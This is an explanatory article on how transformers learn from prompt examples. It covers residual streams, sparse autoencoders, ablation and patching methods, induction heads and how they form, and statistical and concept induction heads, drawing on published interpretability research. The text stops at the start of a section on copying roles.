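# How transformers learn from examples in the prompt: induction circuits, task vectors and sparse features

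## In-context learning, attention heads and sparse features: the background

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task better because of material in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The material can be an instruction, a document or a long conversation, but most research on the mechanism uses input-output examples. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a list of opposites, "hot → cold, big → small, fast → slow". A capable model given this list without the last word continues with "slow".

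The examples teach the model little vocabulary, since it already learned from its training text that "slow" is the opposite of "fast". But a prompt containing only "fast → " doesn't specify the task, because it could also begin a list of synonyms or French translations. The two completed pairs show that the task is to give opposites. An explanation of in-context learning therefore has to cover how the pairs narrow down the task and how the model then applies it to a word that appears in neither pair.

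### Two measures

There are two usual ways of measuring the ability, a distinction that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues drew in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a few input-output examples. For instance, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, put ten examples before each query and ran 100 such prompts for each of 19 language tasks. Few-shot accuracy is most informative when compared with the same model's accuracy without examples, because some answers are easy to guess.

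Token-loss difference measures in-context learning on ordinary text, without needing a task. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before seeing it, so a low loss means a good prediction. The measure is the average loss at the 50th token of long stretches of text minus the average loss at the 500th. If those losses are 3.0 and 2.6 (invented figures), the difference is 0.4, and the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early on. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the other way round, so a more negative score meant more in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt flipped the sign so that higher is better. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices did not change their conclusions. They used the 500th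 token because it is near the end of a 512-token text, and the 50th because the language and the kind of document are clear by then.

This second measure captures every use of earlier text, such as a name that recurs, a topic or a half-repeated sentence. A model could improve at all of these without getting better at antonyms. Yin and Steinhardt found such a split in all but the smallest of the 12 models they studied. Removing one group of attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) lowered few-shot accuracy with little effect on token-loss difference, while removing a different group mainly affected token-loss difference. A result on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other.

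### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens. If each word, arrow and comma in the example is one token, the prompt has ten tokens, and the model predicts "slow" at the tenth, the final arrow.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Every layer then reads the vectors and adds something to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing itself. It is the channel through which all the layers communicate, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Leaving out normalisation, which mostly rescales the vectors, the stream at any position ends up as

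x_final = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

where the embedding is the vector the model started from. A last matrix converts x_final into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which gives probabilities. The sum matters a great deal for research, because a researcher can take out a single term, or swap it for another, and see what happens to "slow".

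Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP computes W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of σ(W₁x + b₁) are the layer's neurons. The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. Information from "hot → cold" can therefore reach the final arrow only through attention heads.

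An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side, each adding its own output to the stream. Take a query position q, here the final arrow, and a key position k somewhere before it. The head computes a score:

score(q, k) = (x_q W_Q) · (x_k W_K) / √d

Here x_q and x_k are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, W_Q and W_K are weight matrices, the dot stands for the dot product, and d is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. A softmax over all positions up to and including q turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. With scores of 3 for "fast" and 1 each for "cold" and "small", and everything else negligible, the weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head then adds a weighted mixture to the stream at q:

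output(q) = Σ_k weight(q, k) · x_k W_V W_O

Elhage and colleagues split the head into two circuits. The QK circuit, made of W_Q and W_K, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit, made of W_V and W_O, determines what information the head passes on from those positions. Researchers can study the two separately by recording the attention weights in one run and holding them fixed, which makes the head's output a linear function of the vectors it reads. The OV circuit may pass on a token's identity or just a single property, and Elhage and colleagues mention heads in somewhat larger models that carried over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Induction heads, the best-known heads in this literature, copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

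Heads in later layers read a residual stream that earlier heads have already changed. The attention score between two positions can therefore depend on information that came from other positions, which makes attention hard to follow by eye in all but very small models.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A researcher may know that an attention head moved information from "cold" to the final arrow without knowing what that information was. Examining individual neurons often doesn't answer this, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to unrelated things, such as citations, Korean text and football scores.

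The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. A simple example in two dimensions has three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction is 1. The dot product with each of the other directions is −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. If two features are active together, each with strength 1, the dot product for each of them is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works as long as features are rarely active at the same time, but each of the two coordinates responds to more than one feature.

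Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to represent every feature separately. A research note on the Alignment Forum, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives three ways this can happen: the features may be orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, the network may represent them nonlinearly, or it may build up its representations without any discrete features. Barez and colleagues also report recent findings that the wide hidden layer of an MLP is easier to interpret directly than researchers had assumed.

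Even without superposition, individual coordinates of the residual stream can be hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior, so nothing ties a meaning to a particular axis. There is therefore good reason to search the stream for directions rather than single coordinates.

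### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that carries out this search. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and many have a meaning that people can read. For an activation h, such as the residual stream at the final arrow, the SAE computes

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

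decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The vector z is usually several times longer than h but consists mostly of zeros. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and z_i is that feature's strength. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but the derivative of a count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. The standard penalty is therefore the sum of the strengths. Developers also fix the length of each decoder column, typically at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every column, without making z any sparser.

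Here is a decomposition with invented numbers and invented labels. Let the activation at the final arrow be h = (2.2, 1.6), and let the dictionary hold three directions:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| "an adjective came just before" | (1, 0) |
| "this is a list" | (0, 1) |
| "an opposite comes next" | (0.6, 0.8) |

We can write h exactly as 2.2 of "adjective" plus 1.6 of "list", or as 1 of "adjective" plus 2 of "opposite", since (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). Both use two features, so we can't choose between them by counting features. The strengths add up to 3.8 in the first case and 3.0 in the second. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.38 and 0.30, so the combination with "opposite" is better under the SAE objective. Using "opposite" alone, at its best-fitting strength of 2.6, leaves a squared error of 0.64 and gives a total loss of 0.90.

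The penalty also shrinks the feature strengths. For this dictionary, the loss is lowest at strengths of about 0.97 and 1.97, slightly below the true 1 and 2, because shrinking them a little lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. Top-k SAEs, for example, keep only the k strongest features and need no penalty on size, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

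A transcoder has the same parts but takes an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce that layer's output, so its features describe a computation, not just a state. A crosscoder takes the activations of several layers at once and reconstructs them all from one shared set of features, so a feature that persists across layers appears only once.

None of these losses rewards features for being meaningful. People label the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which each one is most active. An experiment is needed to find out whether the model's output depends on a feature at all.

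### Testing for cause

Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a head has a large output on every prompt, replacing it with zeros can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to antonyms. The mean also depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over antonym prompts alone would still contain the information that the task is antonyms, whereas an average over many tasks, which Yin and Steinhardt used, should remove most of it.

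If ablating a head stops the model from predicting "slow", the head was necessary on those prompts. A head may still matter even if ablating it changes little, because some models contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then perform its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such compensation made up about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 0.3 of it.

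Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run instead of deleting it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ingredients: a clean input, a corrupted input, a site inside the model, and a numerical measure of the behaviour. For the antonym task, the corrupted prompt could be "hot → small, big → cold, fast → ", which keeps the same words but shuffles the answers. The site could be one head's output at the final arrow, and the measure could be the logit of "slow" minus the logit of a wrong answer such as "quick". If this difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted prompt, and 2.6 on the corrupted prompt with the head's clean output patched in, the patch restores (2.6 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 60%, of the gap.

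Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. If the answer needs both of two heads, restoring one alone doesn't recover it, but breaking either one disrupts it. If either head is enough, breaking one has no effect, but restoring one recovers the answer. Denoising can also mislead when applied to a late layer, where activations already contain the results of earlier layers. Patching one there can restore "slow" even if earlier components computed the answer.

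Patching can also reveal only components whose output differs between the two prompts. With shuffled answers, a component that only detects a list of pairs has the same output in both runs, so patching it has no effect. Replacing "fast" with "tall" would instead reveal components that process the query word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the choice of measure and corruption can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model. A patching result is therefore more trustworthy when ablation supports it, when it holds on prompts that weren't used to find it, and when patching unrelated activations doesn't have the same effect.

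Steering adds a vector to the residual stream. Kharlapenko and colleagues average the stream at the arrow over many antonym prompts and add the result, a task vector, to a prompt that contains no examples. If "fast → " now yields "slow", the vector is sufficient to make the model perform the task. This does not prove that the unaltered model uses that vector to produce "slow". Barez and colleagues also note that a direction that steers a behaviour need not be the only way the model represents it. A careful study also checks that the vector does not affect other tasks, since a vector that raised the probability of "slow" after any prompt would pass the first test.

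Researchers combine such results into a circuit, a set of components and connections meant to explain a behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and according to Barez and colleagues they usually explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

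Researchers can use these tools to investigate which components turn "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" into the answer "slow", and whether the same ones do it in small and large models. The benefit of then describing the work of those components in sparse features is less obvious. A list of heads shows the route the information takes, and researchers hope that features will also show what the information is, in units that hold up when tested with the same interventions.

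## Induction heads: copying what followed last time

Text tends to repeat itself, so if B followed A once, B is a good guess when A appears again. Induction heads apply this rule, which works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs.

One test passage was the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, in which the name "Dursleys" recurs. The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears a second time, an induction head raises the probability of "leys".

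### Two heads in two layers

The induction head can't do this alone. It has to attend to the first "leys" because "urs" came before it, and the embedding of "leys" holds no information about its neighbours. A head in the first layer supplies that information. This previous-token head attends, at every position, to the position just before. At "leys" it therefore reads "urs" and adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream:

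x = e_leys + e_urs M

Here e_leys and e_urs are the embeddings of the two tokens, and M is the product W_V W_O of the previous-token head. The residual stream at "leys" now holds the embedding of "leys" plus information that "urs" came before it.

In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "urs" and compares it with the key at every earlier position. Its score for the first "leys", before the division by √d, is

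(e_urs W_Q) · (e_leys W_K) + (e_urs W_Q) · (e_urs M W_K)

where W_Q and W_K now belong to the induction head. The first term compares the current token with the token at the key position, and in an induction head it matters little. The second term compares the current token with the mark, and training makes it large when the two are the same token. In effect the keys have moved one place to the right, so a search for "urs" finds the token after "urs". The head's OV circuit then copies: it converts the token at the attended position into a higher logit for that same token.

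The softmax determines how much of the head's attention goes to the match. Suppose the score is 8 at the match and 0 at 99 other positions. The match gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + 99) = 2981 / 3080, or about 97% of the attention. A score of 4 would give it only 36%. In a longer text with 8,191 other positions, a score of 8 gives the match only 27%, and it would need a score of about 12.4 to get 97% again. If "urs" occurred twice before, and both matches score 8 among 98 other positions, each gets about 49%. If the text continued differently after each occurrence, the head supports both continuations.

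An induction head's attention weights add up to one, so the head must attend to something even when nothing matches. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect on the output.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition (key composition), because the later head's W_K reads what the earlier head wrote. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output feeds the query instead. In V-composition, that output feeds the value, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head has already moved.

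The circuit needs two layers because K-composition requires one head to use another's output, and heads in the same layer all read the stream before any of them has added to it. In a one-layer model, the score at "leys" therefore depends on "urs" and "leys" but not on what came before "leys". Such a model can still copy, and Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model did so, but those heads rely on learned statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. They might repeat "leys" after "urs" if "Dursleys" appeared often in the training text, but they could not do the same for a name made up of random tokens.

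K-composition with a previous-token head is the simplest design for an induction head. The query at the second "urs" also contains information about the token before it, "D", and some induction heads match on several preceding tokens instead of one. Olsson and colleagues also report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In this mechanism, a head in an earlier layer attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there, which is Q-composition. This requires a model that stores positions in the residual stream, and many models don't.

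### A correction, and a test of the simple account

The 2021 analysis made the two-layer model look simpler than it was. Elhage and colleagues measured composition between two heads by multiplying their matrices and comparing the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) with the norms of the separate matrices. They reported that the second-layer heads composed with a single first-layer head, and only through their keys.

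Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, has since published a correction. To save computation, the team's software reordered the matrices inside each product. AB and BA have the same trace, but their norms can differ. For example, if A's only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top right corner and B's is a 1 in the top left, then AB is zero while BA equals A. The mistake produced a number that was highly sensitive to the link between previous-token heads and induction heads and filtered out other links. It affected one diagram. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

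The simple account of the previous-token head is nearly complete, but that of the induction head is only a good first approximation. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested both in a replication, described in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced the attention scores of each head in a two-layer model with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head this avoided. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The remaining contribution of the induction head, about a quarter, came from attention that these rules don't describe.

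### The induction score

Harry Potter is a weak test for induction, because a head that attends to any earlier word likely to come next would often attend to the right place. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. They draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeat the sequence four times, and put a start token in front.

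Not counting the start token, the fifth token of the second repeat is the 30th overall, and its earlier copy is the fifth. An induction head should attend from the 30th token to the sixth, which came right after that copy. The induction score, called the prefix-matching score in the paper, is the average attention from tokens to the tokens right after their earlier copies. A perfect head would score close to 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly would score a few hundredths at most.

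The definition also requires copying. A separate copying score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to with how much it raises logits overall. In a 40-layer model, one head in layer 21 that repeats passages word for word has an induction score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89.

Both scores measure behaviour, so a head can score well whether it uses K-composition or the GPT-2 mechanism. A head with a high score may also do something else on ordinary text. For small attention-only models, though, Olsson and colleagues could check the scores against the weights. They examined the matrix that maps tokens through the OV circuit to the logits. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, which is a rough sign of copying. The copying score agreed well with the share of positive eigenvalues, as did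 the induction score with a similar measure for the QK circuit.

Where the heads form depends on the size of the model. In the small attention-only models, they formed in the last layer, while in the 24- and 40-layer models, most formed in the first half of the layers.

### The case for induction heads in 2022

Olsson and colleagues used this score to investigate a much larger claim, that induction heads, including those that don't require an exact token match, account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning as a difference in token loss, not as few-shot accuracy.

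The researchers analysed 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. Six larger ones had from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were variants, including some with a modified attention mechanism. During training, they saved 200 snapshots of each small model and 14 or 15 of each large one.

In-context learning improved abruptly early in training. Before about 2.5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). By about 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. Heads with high induction scores appeared in the same window. The change was large enough to appear as a bump in the overall training loss curve, the only place where the curve did not flatten steadily. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads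 and little in-context learning.

Predictions of individual tokens shifted as expected from copying. During the change, models became better at predicting "leys" where "The Dursleys" recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Over three quarters of the final token-loss difference appeared in this window, but induction heads may not have caused all of it. Olsson and colleagues point out that the window could be when models first learn to combine layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible besides induction heads. The evidence from timing is also weaker because each large model had only about 15 snapshots.

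They therefore changed the architecture so that a head could do induction without help from an earlier layer. In the modified models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

k_j ← s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "leys" then contains some of the key at "urs", which is just what the previous-token head would have contributed. One-layer models with these "smeared" keys went through the abrupt change that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the timing alone, since the researchers intervened on the one thing that induction needs. Still, it shows that induction is enough to produce the jump in small models, and a large model might have other mechanisms as well.

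The strongest evidence came from ablations. Olsson and colleagues ran over 50,000, one for each head at each snapshot. Each time, they set the head's output to zero and held all attention patterns fixed at their values from an intact run. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Because the patterns stayed fixed, the method doesn't measure what a previous-token head contributes to later attention, so it can't show which half of the circuit matters more.

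Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference between early and late tokens. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. If an ablation impairs the model's use of general knowledge, the context improves its predictions more, and the difference grows.

In models with MLPs the ablations are harder to interpret, since an MLP may combine the outputs of several heads in ways that don't add up. For the large models there were no ablations at all, partly because of the cost. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly:

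| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating for large models rests heavily on continuity, because small and large models change at about the same time and by about the same amount. Olsson and colleagues say the most compelling alternative is that other kinds of composition might form in the same window and together contribute more than induction does. Larger models have room for these because they have more heads. Barez and colleagues also tie the causal evidence to the attention-only model when they restate it in their survey.

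The 0.4-nat figure is about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and the measure starts at the 50th. Token-loss difference therefore misses much of what separates a large model from a small one. This limitation is separate from the split Yin and Steinhardt found between token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy.

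### How the circuit forms

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so an abrupt change needs an explanation. The usual suggestion is that neither half of the circuit is much use without the other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by intervening during training rather than inspecting the model afterwards.

Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a task with images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A", where the correct answer is 0. The labels were drawn afresh for every sequence, so a model could not memorise which label belonged to which character and had to use the prompt. The standard version used 50 characters and five labels.

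The models' accuracy first levelled off at 50%. They had learned to choose one of the two labels in the prompt, which beats the 20% expected from guessing among all five, but they could not yet tell which of the two was correct. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%, just as the second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label. The trained models also handled characters and label pairs they had not seen in training.

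Such a plateau can arise when a result depends on the product of several parts that must all be learned. Suppose training adjusts three numbers a, b and c to minimise ½(1 − abc)². The gradient with respect to a has size (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01, and learning is very slow. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, it is 0.9, about 90 times larger. Each number therefore changes slowly while the other two are small, and learning speeds up once all three have grown a little.

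To find out which parts of the induction circuit behave like a, b and c, Singh and colleagues held some computations at their ideal values from the beginning of training and let the model learn the rest. They call this clamping. They used a model with only one active head in its second layer, and the results were as follows:

| Held at its ideal value | Loss during training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
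| Attention of one previous-token head | much the same |
| The previous-token step as a whole | a sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | nearly smooth decline |
| Previous-token step and matching | smooth decline |

They infer from this that three parts must come together: the previous-token step, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy. The table also shows that a perfect previous-token attention pattern, a sign researchers commonly look for during training, did little by itself to make the change happen earlier.

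The three parts help explain why the training data matter. Singh and colleagues cite earlier findings, including those of Chan and colleagues (2022) and Reddy (2023), that properties of the data affect whether and when in-context learning emerges. In their own experiments, more characters and more labels both delayed the abrupt change. More characters made the match slower to learn without affecting copying, while more labels made copying much harder without slowing the match. They suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction in language models in the same way. This is speculation, because they did not train any models on text.

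### Spare heads

With all eight second-layer heads active, several became induction heads, but most were unnecessary once training had finished. The strongest reached 98% accuracy with all the others switched off, yet ablating it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the weaker heads could evidently make up for its loss. Ablating any other single head had almost no effect. Singh and colleagues also trained models in which only one second-layer head was ever active, and each learned the task, but later. Extra heads seem to speed up learning even if the finished model doesn't need them.

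Their first layer also had redundant heads. Three heads attended to the previous token, and each was enough on its own to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The circuit therefore connected several previous-token heads to several induction heads, and the two-head version is its simplest case. Because of this redundancy, the 2022 ablations, which removed one head at a time, may have understated how much some induction heads contribute.

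Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, offer an account of how heads come to duplicate one another and later divide the work. They studied a transformer with a single attention layer, so their results apply to copying from fixed positions, as the previous-token head does, but not to the full circuit. In their task, the next token depended on the last 12 tokens, in three groups of four, with one group much more informative than the next.

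All three heads first learned to attend to the most informative group, although it would have been efficient to assign one head to each group from the start. Then one head moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and by the end each head had its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the later one cooperative. If the heads began with identical attention weights, they never separated, and the model learned only the first pattern. With too little training data, the model stopped after one or two stages. The number of copying patterns a model learns can therefore depend on the amount of training data and on small random differences at the start, even if its architecture has room for all of them.

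### Induction that fades

A model can also lose in-context learning if training goes on for long enough, a 2023 finding that motivated Singh and colleagues' work. They associate this loss with settings where a model can solve the task in more than one way. For example, if each character kept the same label throughout training, a model could read the label from the prompt or store the pairing in its weights, and the balance between the two solutions could shift as training continued.

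Their own experiment excludes the second solution, because the labels change with every sequence. This let them study how the circuit forms without a competing solution, but it also means the clamping results can't show why induction would later decline. The results do imply that a researcher who finds no induction heads at one checkpoint can't tell from that alone whether the circuit has yet to form or has already faded.

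## Induction on statistics, meanings and abstract roles

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a literal induction head at the final arrow finds the two earlier arrows and copies what followed them. It raises the probability of "cold" and "small", both wrong, and can't raise that of "slow", which doesn't appear in the prompt. Researchers have since found heads that also match and then copy, but for which the thing matched or copied is more general than a single token.

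### Counting earlier matches

The smallest generalisation is to use all earlier matches together. Take this sequence of two symbols:

A B B A B A A B A

The last symbol is A, which has occurred four times before. The symbols that came next were B, B, A and B. A head that scores all four matches equally gives each a quarter of its attention, so it copies a mixture of three quarters B and one quarter A. It needs no separate step for counting. Other rules give different predictions from the same nine symbols:

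| Rule | Count | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the order | five A, four B | A 0.56, B 0.44 |
| Match the last symbol (A) | one A, three B | A 0.25, B 0.75 |
| Match the last two (B A) | one A, one B | A 0.50, B 0.50 |

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences like this one, with two or three symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The researchers drew new probabilities for every sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the prompt. If all possible probabilities are equally likely beforehand, a near-optimal estimate that symbol j follows symbol i is

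(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

where c_ij is the number of times j has followed i so far, N_i is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. In the example, B gets (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.67, and the correction shrinks as the sequence grows.

The trained models came close to the best possible loss, and their attention fitted the two-layer induction circuit. One-layer models failed to learn the task.

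The two-layer models reached this solution in stages. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then used the overall frequencies of the symbols, and after a plateau switched to counting pairs. Relying on overall frequencies seems to delay the switch. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on sequences whose overall frequencies carried no information, they learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues' work assumes unlimited training data, so it leaves open what a model would learn from a fixed set of sequences that it could memorise.

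A model with three heads in each layer learned to predict the next symbol by matching the last two, after first using the simpler rules in order. Models with one head per layer predicted no better than a rule based on counts of symbol pairs.

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found such longer matches in a harder task. The strings came from random automata, machines that move between hidden states and produce a symbol at each move. Each automaton had roughly 4 to 12 states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the test prompts used automata absent from training.

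In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, which together let each position hold information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the last two tokens, so in the sequence "A B C … A B" it attended to C. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head, after the n-gram model, an old method that counts which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the last n − 1 symbols.

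They also compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of simpler methods, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The transformer was 0.21 away from a 3-gram model, 0.31 from an algorithm for reconstructing the automaton, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network that received only n-gram frequencies and learned how to weigh them. This is good evidence for counting, because a transformer that had inferred the automaton should have been closer to the true probabilities. Its layer 5 head would probably also have favoured matches from the same hidden state, but the head didn't appear to.

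Longer matches also help on ordinary text. Akyürek and colleagues built fixed n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters and trained them on 7 billion tokens. The transformer's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) fell by 6.7%, from 16.96 to 15.82. In a model with a different form of attention, heads that matched one token lowered perplexity by 0.7%, while a set that matched one, two and three tokens lowered it by 2.6%. These experiments show that the heads are useful, but not that a large language model develops them by itself.

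Counting doesn't solve the antonym problem, because "slow" has a count of zero and the added 1 in the formula gives it no advantage over any other word that hasn't appeared.

### Copying a meaning

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. They studied Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their test used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing".

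The first prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". In a second prompt, the researchers replaced the first half with other tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then took one head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the first prompt, patched it into the second, and measured the probability of "ax" after the final "w". A head that copies only the next token would promote "w" and contribute nothing to "ax", so a head that promotes "ax" this early probably carries the whole word.

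Feucht and colleagues call such heads concept induction heads. They ranked token induction heads with a similar test on random tokens, and the two rankings had few heads in common. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to the first piece of the word and its concept heads attend to the last, where earlier research had found that models store a word's meaning. The patching effects are tiny. The strongest concept head in Llama-2 raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, which was still about ten times the effect of the next head.

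Ablation gives stronger evidence. The researchers showed the models ten numbered words, followed by a second list that gave their translations, synonyms or antonyms, or simply repeated them. They then mean-ablated the top-ranked heads of each kind, with averages taken over ordinary text. The results for Llama-2 were as follows:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
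| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy drops | little effect |
| Copying nonsense tokens | little effect | fails |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |

English words can still be copied after either ablation because the remaining route can copy them. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2 paraphrased a sentence that the intact model would have repeated word for word. Llama-3 rewrote a Python loop as a single line that does the same thing.

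The separation is less clean in other models. In OLMo-2, ablating concept heads also impaired the copying of nonsense. In Pythia, ablating token heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in that model, which was trained on far fewer tokens than the others (0.3 trillion, against at least 2 trillion).

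Another experiment tested what information the concept heads carry. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2 from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had supplied the word's meaning but not the output language.

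The match itself may still be literal, because a head could find the right place by matching an identical token and then copy a meaning from there. In the "waxwing" prompts, the same random token comes before both copies of the word, and in the vocabulary lists the item numbers recur. So these results are better evidence for a more abstract copy than for a more abstract match. They also only partly explain "fast → slow", since concept heads could provide the meaning of "fast", but other heads must provide the instruction to give its opposite.

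Ren, Guo and colleagues wrote about semantic induction slightly earlier, in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024). They used the term for heads that encode syntactic and semantic relations between words, and studied InternLM2-1.8B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each. Feucht and colleagues instead select heads by their ability to copy words made up of several tokens.

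### Copying a role

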